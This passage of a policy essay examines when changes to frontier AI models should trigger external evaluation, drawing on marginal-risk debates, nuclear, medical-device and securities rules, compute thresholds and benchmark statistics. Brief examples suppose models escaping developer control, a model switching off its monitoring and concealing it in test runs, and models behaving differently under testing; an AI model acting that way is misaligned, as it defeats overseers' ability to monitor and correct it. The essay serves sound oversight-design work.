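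Anthropic's equivalent in 2023 allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and the resulting risk was serious. The current policy requires more disclosure. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its contribution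 to the total is small.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line that made its adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. It kept a provision for adjusting security when a model's abilities aren't "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security.

These clauses concern safeguards and security, and none of them exempts a company from external evaluation. The same reasoning could easily be applied to evaluation triggers, where it would be weaker. A strong safeguard on one model may achieve little if attackers can use an unprotected rival model, but evaluating the first model still produces information, which may be the only independent information about either model.

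### The case for marginal risk and the drift it allows

One argument for judging models by their marginal risk is that testing a new model in depth is wasteful if it gives attackers nothing they lack, because the evaluators could be examining one that adds risk. Strict safeguards also take money and time, and a company that adopts them alone may lose business to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. Anthropic argues against pausing alone on similar grounds. Williams and colleagues give a similar example from outside AI. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more to be fairly low, though those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

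Much depends on whether the total really stays the same. Williams and colleagues set out what must be true before a company can lower its safeguards without adding to the risk of misuse:

- Attackers know about the competitor's less protected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

They consider the last condition unlikely because models have complementary strengths, and they consider the other two questionable. A terrorist may use the most famous model without knowing that a less famous one would help more. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. And if each of two poorly controlled models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%.

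The company must also judge a competitor's model correctly. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't yet determine whether the model had passed a threshold. A rival's model would presumably be harder for Anthropic to judge, and it can't see most of that model's safeguards. Developers have occasionally tested one another's models, which helps, but commercial pressure gives a company a reason to underrate its competitors' safeguards.

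Total risk can rise even when each comparison with the baseline is accurate. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, every new model can look nearly harmless while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. Stelling and colleagues also warn of a collective weakening of standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts fixed historical standards with marginal risk in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), and Williams and colleagues report that the Forum saw a danger of "risk creep" in the marginal approach.

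Relative baselines produce drift only when they allow a small increase each time and the result becomes the new baseline. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because this rule allows no increase, applying it repeatedly can't produce drift. Trains differ from AI models, though, in that a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new model often joins others that remain in use.

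Other critics reject the concept of marginal risk altogether. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reader disagreed, giving the example of three developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough to prevent this. In the example, whether everyone dies depends on the first such AI built.

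On those numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³), or 89.3%. If one developer quit, it would still be 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or 86.4%. One developer's marginal contribution is about 3 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the total, so the reader's arithmetic is right. But each of the three developers could excuse itself by saying it adds only 3 points, even though together they create a risk of almost 90%.

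The post also objects on moral grounds that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. Some courts take a similar view. Williams and colleagues give the example of a miner who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could correctly say that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

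This is a good argument against using the market as the only baseline. It doesn't show that comparisons are useless, since someone with ten evaluators and thirty models still has to choose which models to evaluate. Aviation avoids the problem by setting an absolute limit. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI models well enough to apply such a limit.

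### Risk before and after safeguards

Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, can stay level while inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, rises. A developer can then release a much more capable model and claim that it adds no risk.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 serious attempts to misuse an old model, 10 would succeed without safeguards. The safeguards stop 90% of those, so one succeeds. With the new model, 20 attempts would succeed without safeguards, but the developer has improved its safeguards and says they now stop 95%. If that's right, one attempt still succeeds, so residual risk hasn't changed even though inherent risk has doubled.

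The claim could well be true, but it depends on the new safeguards stopping 95% of attempts. If they are no better than the old ones, two attempts succeed and residual risk has doubled as well. If they stop only 80%, because attackers have found a way round them, residual risk has quadrupled. According to Ziosi and colleagues, evidence about how well AI safeguards work is severely limited, and some safeguards have no sustained record of real use. A claim of "no added risk" that rests on better safeguards is therefore a good reason for an outside test. The evaluators should attack the safeguards instead of measuring what the model knows.

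Developers can reach the same conclusion in other ways. They can argue that a rival's model is equally dangerous, which an outsider with access to both models could check by testing them under the same conditions. Or they can argue that a fall in one risk offsets a rise in another. Some risk management standards permit this, but it is hard to say how much protection against hacking would make up for more help with biological weapons.

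A trigger would therefore work better if it were based on inherent risk. Most developers' frameworks already set their thresholds in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a capability threshold marks the point where a model could pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". Residual risk is the right measure for deciding later whether to release the model. The trigger would also need to cover any weakening of safeguards, which raises residual risk without changing inherent risk.

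### When risk rises and the model stays the same

A developer can also add risk by giving more people access to an unchanged model, even though its test scores stay the same. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious crime with the model's help. There is probably no such person among 10,000 vetted customers, but there are about a hundred among 100 million members of the public.

New tools, such as Wren's web browser, have a similar effect. Better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and carry out long tasks, does too. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding or a new method of attack may require new safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay the same. Outsiders can introduce either one after release, without the developer's involvement.

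Releasing a model's weights is the most drastic change, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. In the example above, successful misuse would rise from one attempt in 1,000 to as many as 20 in 1,000, not counting any new users.

Releasing a dangerous open-weight model would raise the market baseline for other developers, who could then say that their own models add little risk to it. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice permits this comparison for security (protecting the weights from theft), but find it less clear whether developers may use it for other safety measures.

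Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and cover its tools, access and setting less systematically. A trigger that compares one model with another also neglects these factors. A drafter could fix much of this by comparing deployments, with a baseline that records the tools, safeguards and types of user as well as the model. Some changes, such as publishing the weights or opening a restricted model to the general public, are also easy to identify without estimating risk, and could trigger an evaluation by themselves.

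## How nuclear, medical-device and securities rules define a significant change

Even with a good baseline, somebody has to decide how large a difference from it counts as "material" or "substantial". Other fields have argued over such words for decades. American nuclear engineers attached numbers to "minimal", the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned "significantly" into a series of questions, and the Supreme Court defined "material" by what would matter to a reasonable investor. Each solution depends on something that frontier AI lacks, but parts of all three are worth adopting.

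### "More than a minimal increase" at a nuclear plant

The operator of an American nuclear plant can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant. The limits are in 10 CFR 50.59, a federal regulation whose text, as of July 2026, is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that would cause more than a minimal increase in any of these:

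- the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report covers
- the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- the consequences of such an accident
- the consequences of such a malfunction

Four further criteria, which don't use the word "minimal", require the operator to get approval if the change could cause a new type of accident, give a malfunction a new result, exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, or depart from the safety report's methods of calculation.

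The baseline for judging a change is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the assumptions behind the calculations. A seemingly trivial change can contradict one of those assumptions. Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, gives the example of a plant that moves from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, with operators making their rounds every six hours instead of every four. If the safety report assumes that a broken pipe goes unnoticed for four hours, the guidance requires a full evaluation of the new schedule (NEI, 2000).

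The regulation dates from 1962, according to the NRC. For decades it required approval for any change that might make an accident even slightly more likely or more severe. Operators and regulators applied this differently. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), submitted to the NRC's commissioners, covered areas where industry practice differed from what the agency's staff expected. In March 1998 the commissioners decided to let operators make "minimal increases" without approval, and the revised regulation followed in 1999. If a trigger covers every increase in risk, and a literal reading would catch almost every change, each company ends up deciding for itself which changes count.

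### Putting numbers on "minimal"

The regulation doesn't define "minimal" either. NEI's guidance does, and the NRC endorsed it in NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). Operators normally rely on engineering judgement, but if they calculate the effects of a change, an increase is minimal when:

- the accident's frequency rises by no more than 10%, or stays below one in a million per year
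- the likelihood of a malfunction no more than doubles
- the radiation dose from the accident rises by no more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the legal limit, and stays within a lower guideline for that type of accident

Suppose a plant replaces the crane that moves its fuel, and the new crane requires changes to the building's ventilation. Because one change makes the other necessary, the operator can evaluate them together. The dose figures in the table come from one of NEI's own examples, and the other figures are invented. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose.)

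| What the operator calculates | Before | After | Largest minimal increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped fuel, per 1,000 years | 1.00 | 1.08 | 10% | Minimal |
| Chance that a filter fails when needed | 0.2% | 0.3% | Double | Minimal |
| Thyroid dose at the site boundary | 25 rem | 65 rem | 27.5 rem | Needs approval |

The legal limit for this dose is 300 rem, which is 275 rem above the current dose, and a tenth of that gap is 27.5 rem. The 40-rem increase is therefore too large, even though the new total is below the 75-rem guideline. The operator can't compensate by making the accident rarer, because each criterion applies separately under NEI's guidance.

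The 10% test for frequency makes sense only because the NRC has already accepted the plant's existing risk. Nobody has accepted a starting level of risk for AI models in this way. If applied to AI, the test would require approval for a rise in the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.001% to 0.002%, but not for the far larger rise from 10% to 11%.

The baseline also moves, because changes an operator has already made under the regulation count as part of the safety report when the operator evaluates the next change. Eight successive increases of 10% could therefore more than double an accident's frequency (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without approval, unless they first moved the accident into a more frequent category. For doses, the guideline value caps the cumulative increase. From 25 rem, the largest increase that counts as minimal would bring the dose to 52.5 rem, and the next could bring it only to 75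 rem.

An advisory committee of the NRC complained that the 10% figure for doses "lacks sufficient justification", although the agency's staff and the industry both supported it. The figure remained, and a draft appendix by NEI (2011) used the same test for newer reactor designs. The figure is partly a convention, but an operator and an inspector who do the same calculation will get the same answer. Under California's law, two people could disagree about whether a model has been "substantially modified".

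### Core damage frequency and the backfit rule

When a nuclear plant operator asks the NRC to approve a change to the plant's licensing basis, it can support the request with an estimate of how much the change would raise core damage frequency, the yearly chance that the reactor's fuel overheats and is severely damaged. The estimate comes from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 sorts these increases into three bands.

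| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | "Very small": normally considered, whatever the plant's total |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | "Small": considered only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Not normally considered |

For large early releases of radioactive material, the bands are ten times stricter. Under the guide, the boundaries are approximate, and operators should track the cumulative effect of their changes. Because the guide covers total risk as well as the increase, it handles drift better than the 10% test does.

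A single measure can also miss some risks. The new crane would barely change the core damage estimate, because dropping a fuel assembly in a storage building doesn't damage the reactor's core. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would therefore keep the dose test and the other criteria while letting operators use core damage estimates to show that an increase in accident frequency or in the likelihood of a malfunction is minimal. The operator would need a risk model that the NRC had found acceptable for an earlier application, and would have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection. The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final version before the commission around the end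 of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The NRC must meet a much higher threshold to impose a change on an operator. Under the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, it must normally show that a new requirement would bring a "substantial increase" in the overall protection of the public, and that the benefit justifies the cost. It doesn't have to show this if the change is necessary for adequate protection or to make the plant comply with existing rules. The fourth revision of the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines* describes a screening step that rejects some proposals because the remaining risk is already acceptably low. It also values each person-rem of radiation avoided at $2,000, so sparing 10,000 people one rem each would count as a benefit of $20 million.

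In nuclear regulation, "minimal" limits how much risk a company can add without permission. The backfit rule uses "substantial" to limit what the regulator can demand. A clause that requires external evaluation only for "substantial additional risk" applies the higher threshold to the company's own changes. A drafter who picks "substantial" because it sounds demanding should know that it protects companies in the backfit rule. The higher threshold may still be justified, since AI evaluators are scarce and a "more than minimal" trigger could overwhelm them.

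### What AI evaluators could take from the reactor rules

The nuclear numbers depend on accident models that nobody has for AI. A plant's engineers know roughly how often pumps fail, which failures lead to which accidents, and how much radiation would escape. A 10% increase in the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic means little if estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a hundred. Stelling and colleagues point out that traditional high-risk industries learned from accidents over many years, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible or global. They also found that most AI companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The nuclear criterion about a "different type" of accident would be hard to apply to AI because there is no reasonably complete list of known accident types.

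The shift-change example is more useful because it involves no probabilities. The operator only has to notice that a written assumption is no longer true. AI evaluators could similarly list the assumptions behind their findings, such as that the model has no web browser, that it uses at most a certain amount of computing power per task, and that a monitoring system checks its output. If a change broke any of these assumptions, the evaluation would be reopened. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends something similar for audits. Auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. The list would have to be fairly short, because otherwise every update would break an assumption on it.

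The rule about methods of calculation also transfers well to AI. According to the NRC, its staff in 1997 rejected comparisons between results from different methods: an operator had to use the same valid method to analyse the plant before and after the change. An AI developer would be making the same kind of comparison if it tested its old model with one benchmark and its new model with another. Under the eighth criterion of 50.59, an operator also can't switch to a more lenient method without approval. A strict version of this rule would be a problem for AI because benchmarks go out of date quickly. Nuclear operators have a similar complaint about old computer codes, and the NRC now proposes to approve an operator's process for validating its methods instead of reviewing each new method. Outsiders could approve an AI developer's process for choosing tests in the same way.

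The dose test has a rough equivalent for AI models. Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at a score of 60% and its current model scores 40%. A gain of more than 2 points, a tenth of the gap, would trigger an evaluation. At a score of 50%, a gain of more than 1 point would be enough. The trigger becomes more sensitive as the model approaches the threshold, and nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. However, the standard error on a 500-problem benchmark is about two points, so the developer would need a much larger test to apply the rule near the threshold. The developer could also adopt triggers that need no calculation. NEI's guidance always requires approval for a change that reduces redundancy or independence between safety systems, and an AI rule could similarly require an evaluation whenever a developer removes one of two independent safeguards.

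An operator that decides it doesn't need approval must record its reasons in a written evaluation and send the NRC summaries at least every 24 months. Two years would be far too long for AI, since developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time. The NRC also has to be able to check these records, with the help of inspectors stationed at the plants. Even the NRC's capacity to do this is under strain. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people.

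### The FDA's questions about software changes

Many moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81, the manufacturer needs a new submission for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. "Could" is broader than the "would" in most of the nuclear criteria, because it covers effects the manufacturer doesn't expect.

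In 2017 the FDA published *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*, which contains a flowchart. In simplified form, the manufacturer works through these questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it needs no new submission.
2. Does the change only return the device to the specification that the FDA most recently cleared? If so, it needs no new submission.
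3. Does it introduce or alter a risk that could cause significant harm and that the cleared version doesn't effectively control? If so, the manufacturer must submit.
4. Does it require a new or modified safeguard against a hazard that could cause significant harm? If so, the manufacturer must submit.
5. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the device's intended use? If so, the manufacturer must submit.

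A manufacturer that answers no to the last three questions still has to consider further factors, test the change to confirm its expectations and record its reasoning. All three questions contain the word "significant", so the manufacturer still has to use judgement, but only about a particular hazard or function. The flowchart also settles easy cases early. An insulin pump maker that repairs a security flaw without affecting anything else can stop at the first question, while one that rewrites the formula for calculating the dose will probably have to submit.

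The manufacturer must compare the changed device with the version that the FDA most recently cleared, and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. Small changes therefore can't keep moving the baseline, although they can under the nuclear regulation. The equivalent for AI is comparing a model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

Under questions like these, Wren, the hypothetical AI model, would probably have needed a new submission for its June update. The update gave Wren a web browser and a place to run code. This created a new risk that Wren would attack outside networks, which evaluators of the March version had no reason to consider. The update was also neither a security repair nor a return to an earlier specification. The developer would answer these questions without comparing Wren's benchmark scores with those of a larger model.

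The fifth question is much harder to transfer to frontier models. A program that detects strokes on brain scans has one intended use, a known group of patients and a measurable error rate. A frontier model can mark homework, draft contracts and look for software flaws, so almost any improvement affects some intended use, and the most dangerous uses aren't intended. Drafters could replace the intended use with a list of specific routes to harm, as the EU's code does with its risk scenarios, and ask whether the change makes any of them easier. This test would cover only the listed dangers.

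### Approving changes in advance

AI devices raise a further problem because their makers may want to retrain them often. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In its final guidance on these plans for AI software, issued in December 2024, the FDA recommends that each plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. The usual rules apply to other changes.

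The maker of the stroke program might get approval to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, provided the program still detects at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The maker couldn't use the plan to make the program look for tumours.

Frontier developers could agree on similar plans with outside evaluators. A plan might cover further training to improve a model's writing, as long as its scores on cyber and biology tests stayed within an agreed margin and the developer added no tools. Routine updates would take up little of the evaluators' time, but giving the model a web browser would require an evaluation. The EU's code already has developers define trigger points in advance, but they set them themselves, whereas device makers need the FDA's agreement.

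The main weakness is that a frontier developer often can't predict what further training will do. Teaching a model to write better code may also make it better at breaking into computers. A plan for a general-purpose model would therefore have to describe each update beforehand and set limits on the test results afterward, and it would be only as good as those tests. It should also expire after a fixed time, since attackers may find ways to draw more capability from an unchanged model.

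### "Material" to a reasonable investor

Securities law relies much less on numbers or flowcharts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about omissions from a company's statement to shareholders, the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower standard that would cover any fact a shareholder *might* consider important, because companies would then protect themselves by disclosing masses of trivia.

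*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had falsely denied in public that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The company argued that such talks become material only once the two sides agree on the deal's price and structure. The Court rejected this bright-line rule. It held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so early talks can be material if the merger would be important enough.

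This reasoning would help interpret "foreseeable and material risk" in the state laws on frontier AI. A court interpreting California's SB 53 wouldn't have to follow *Basic*, a securities case, though a lawyer would surely cite it. A developer that applied *Basic* couldn't dismiss a very large disaster merely because it was unlikely. But if the possible harm is as large as human extinction, almost any probability above zero could seem material, and "material" would no longer help anyone choose which models to test.

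The *TSC* test has a more practical use because it ties materiality to a decision. An AI trigger could treat a change as material if it would probably affect a reasonable safety evaluator's advice on whether or how to release the model. This standard is still vague, but it is better than asking whether a change is "substantial" in the abstract, because evaluators could say before any testing which results would change their advice.

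### Rules of thumb and weak evidence

Accountants had long treated misstatements of less than 5% as immaterial. In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99), which allows 5% as a starting point but not exclusive reliance on any percentage. A small misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, increases managers' pay or conceals an illegal transaction. For example, a company that earned $98 million but reported the $100 million analysts expected has overstated its profit by only about 2%, but the error hides the shortfall.

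Small gains in capability can matter for a similar reason. If an AI model that could complete nine steps of a ten-step cyberattack now completes all ten, an unskilled attacker could use it without an expert's help. A sensible trigger might therefore treat a gain of, say, five points as material by default, and list the circumstances in which a smaller gain also counts. SAB 99 also requires companies to consider misstatements both separately and together, and doesn't let them excuse one error with another in the opposite direction. Nuclear operators can't trade one criterion against another either, so it is harder to defend a rule that lets an AI developer offset more biological risk with less cyber risk.

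In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that reports of a risk can be material even if there are too few to be statistically significant. Investors had sued Matrixx for not disclosing reports that some users of Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of the company's sales, had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that statistical significance was required, but the Court reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence and that reasonable investors may do so too. It added that a few reports aren't automatically material, and that their source, content and context matter.

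Suppose an AI model switches off its monitoring in none of 50 test runs, and its successor does so in 3 of 50. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 24% of the time, far above the usual 5% threshold, so a developer that required statistical significance would ignore the difference. Under the reasoning in *Matrixx*, the developer would examine the three runs, and they would be enough to make the change material if the model had deliberately concealed what it was doing.

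NEI's nuclear guidance, by contrast, lets the operator treat an effect as negligible if uncertainty makes it impossible to conclude that an accident's frequency has changed. That may be reasonable for a replacement valve that meets well-tested engineering standards, but for frontier AI it would reward developers for running small or noisy tests. The approach in *Matrixx* suits an evaluation trigger better, because the evaluation is meant to resolve the uncertainty, and a false alarm takes some of the evaluators' time but isn't a finding that the model is unsafe.

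### Lawsuits after the fact

Companies take these vague standards seriously largely because investors and the SEC can sue them. Lawyers can obtain internal documents, and a court can decide years later what the company should have disclosed. Basic denied merger talks for the last time in 1978, and the Supreme Court ruled on the case in 1988. The *Matrixx* ruling came roughly seven years after the events in the case and merely allowed the investors' suit to proceed.

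Such delays are tolerable when the harm is financial and damages can repay it, but they would be much less tolerable if a model had helped someone start an epidemic, because no developer could compensate everyone affected. The public also has less power to enforce the AI laws than investors have to enforce securities law. A securities class action can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the maximum penalty under California's SB 53.

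Securities law applies directly to AI companies that sell shares, including Anthropic, whose share-offering documents contained a warning about its research threshold. The risk of lawsuits may well make such warnings franker than a voluntary safety report. But the law protects investors, so a developer could satisfy it by fully disclosing a danger without letting any outsider test the model.

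## Measuring whether risk has risen

Nuclear engineers can calculate the radiation dose from an accident before and after a change to the plant. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a frontier model, so a materiality test is circular. Finding out whether a new model adds substantial risk requires a good evaluation, but the test triggers one only if the model adds substantial risk.

If a developer's quick test overstates a model's risk, outside evaluators come in and notice, but if it understates the risk, nobody comes in to find the mistake. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Suppose a developer screens 40 models, ten of which are materially riskier than their baselines. The screen flags eight models, and outsiders confirm that six of them are riskier. The developer can truthfully say that three-quarters of the flagged models were riskier, but the screen missed four others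 among the 32 that no outsider examined. If outsiders also evaluated eight of those 32, chosen at random, they would on average include one of the four.

A milder version of the problem affects how much access evaluators get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a significant jump in capability, and white-box access a "step-change". Matching access to the size of the change saves effort and limits security risks. But they also argue that evaluators with deeper access miss fewer dangerous abilities. An update wrongly judged minor would therefore get the evaluation least likely to reveal the mistake. A developer can reduce this danger by giving black-box evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

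### A cheap screen before a deeper test

Developers usually avoid the circularity by starting with a test that requires few enough resources to run on many models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of assessment that a developer can use in sequence.

| Assessment | What the developer does | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compares benchmark scores with those of a model it has already assessed | Days |
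| Bottleneck | Tests whether the model removes an obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill | A few days to a couple of weeks, sometimes longer |
| Threat simulation | Runs through much of an attack, for example with and without the model's help | Too expensive to repeat for every model |

As with outside assessments, the Forum's advice depends on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold. A modest rise in scores may justify deeper testing near the threshold but not far from it. Many developers may also run fuller tests after a set rise in performance or a set period of time, however distant the threshold seems. The Forum adds that developers may prefer to test too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

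The screen has to catch most of the models that deserve a closer look, even if it doesn't estimate their risk accurately. Benchmarks can miss such models because many are only indirectly related to harm. A model that has just learned to operate a computer may open new routes for an attacker even if it scores below its predecessor on standard questions. Testing each model alone also misses combinations, such as one model that plans well and another that is good at carrying out plans. Models may also behave differently during testing. Because prompts and tools keep improving after a release, the Forum suggests that developers could treat some results as valid only for a limited time.

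### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is an even easier screen to apply, since a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used a variant called effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. A model had four times the effective compute of an older one if it performed as well on relevant tasks as the older model would have with four times the training compute. Doubling the compute and making the training methods twice as efficient would produce this fourfold increase.

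The policy required Anthropic itself to carry out a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase over the last comprehensively assessed model or six months' worth of fine-tuning and better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic used time for the second condition because it had no better metric for such improvements. If a model met neither condition, further testing was unnecessary under the policy, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment at any time.

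Anthropic's measure was better than a count of computing operations because it depended on what the model could do. But it applied to pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and Anthropic said that how to measure it was an open research question. A model that improved greatly through later training could have gone up to six months without a comprehensive assessment. The company dropped the fourfold trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

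The European Commission uses raw compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties. According to its *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company's duties then cover only the modification. Freshfields explains that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it should use a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

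The one-third threshold produces odd results for the largest models. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, a company could add 1.9 × 10^25 more and stay below the threshold. That is almost twice the total at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company that couldn't estimate the original figure would reach its threshold at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the limit for a company that could. The guidelines aren't binding, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission will judge case by case what counts as a significant change and expects few current modifications to reach one-third.

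The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by that developer is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The Code of Practice covers such updates separately.

Training compute has also become a worse guide to capability. Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI was getting better returns from training after the initial phase. A trigger that required more compute than GPT-4.5 would have missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning can take very little compute and still raise the risk greatly.

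The software around a model and the compute it uses to answer questions can matter as much as its training. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for the model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both scores came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference isn't progress over time.

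The scores don't show a substantial increase in risk either, since they compare Astra with itself, and solving puzzles isn't a dangerous ability. They show how easily a change of harness could create or hide an increase. A developer that tested its old model with a custom harness and its new one without it might miss a large gain. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is sensible for ranking models. But if attackers could get a similar harness, an evaluator estimating what they could achieve should also look at the higher score.

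The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute thresholds are at best an initial filter, because they can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large, harmless ones. A compute threshold can still be useful as one trigger for evaluation, provided that staying below it doesn't exempt a developer from other tests.

### How small benchmarks hide real gains

Suppose a developer tests two models, each on its own random sample of 200 questions from a benchmark, and each model answers about half correctly. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Because the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points.

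The measured difference has a standard error of 5 points, so by the usual convention it is statistically significant if it is at least 9.8 points, or 1.96 standard errors. If the new model is really 5 points better, the measured difference will average 5 points and will reach 9.8, which is 0.96 standard errors higher, about 17% of the time. The developer would therefore miss the improvement in about five comparisons out of six. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer would need about 1,570 questions for each model.

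Giving both models the same questions would help, since otherwise one model may score higher just because its sample was easier. Suppose the new model solves 20 questions that the old one failed, fails 10 that the old one solved, and gets the same result on the other 170. The gain is 10 out of 200, again 5 points. But the standard error of the difference is now √((0.15 − 0.05²) ÷ 200), or about 2.7 points, where 0.15 is the share of questions on which the models differed. A significance test would detect a true 5-point gain of this kind about 45% of the time.

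That is still a poor screen. The developer can improve it by no longer requiring statistical significance and by ordering a deeper test after a smaller rise.

| Questions | Rise that triggers a deeper test | Chance of catching a true 5-point gain | Chance of flagging an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 9.8 points (significant) | 17% | 2.5% |
| Separate samples | Any rise | 84% | 50% |
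| Same questions | 5.3 points (significant) | 45% | 2.5% |
| Same questions | 2 points | 87% | 23% |

The last row seems the best compromise if the deeper test takes a few days, though 23% may be too many false alarms if each one takes a month of outsiders' time. Under the EU's benchmark condition, which excuses differences within a negligible margin of error, a developer whose test has few questions and a large margin of error could more easily claim a tie. A drafter could prevent this by specifying how large a rise counts and how reliably the test must detect it.

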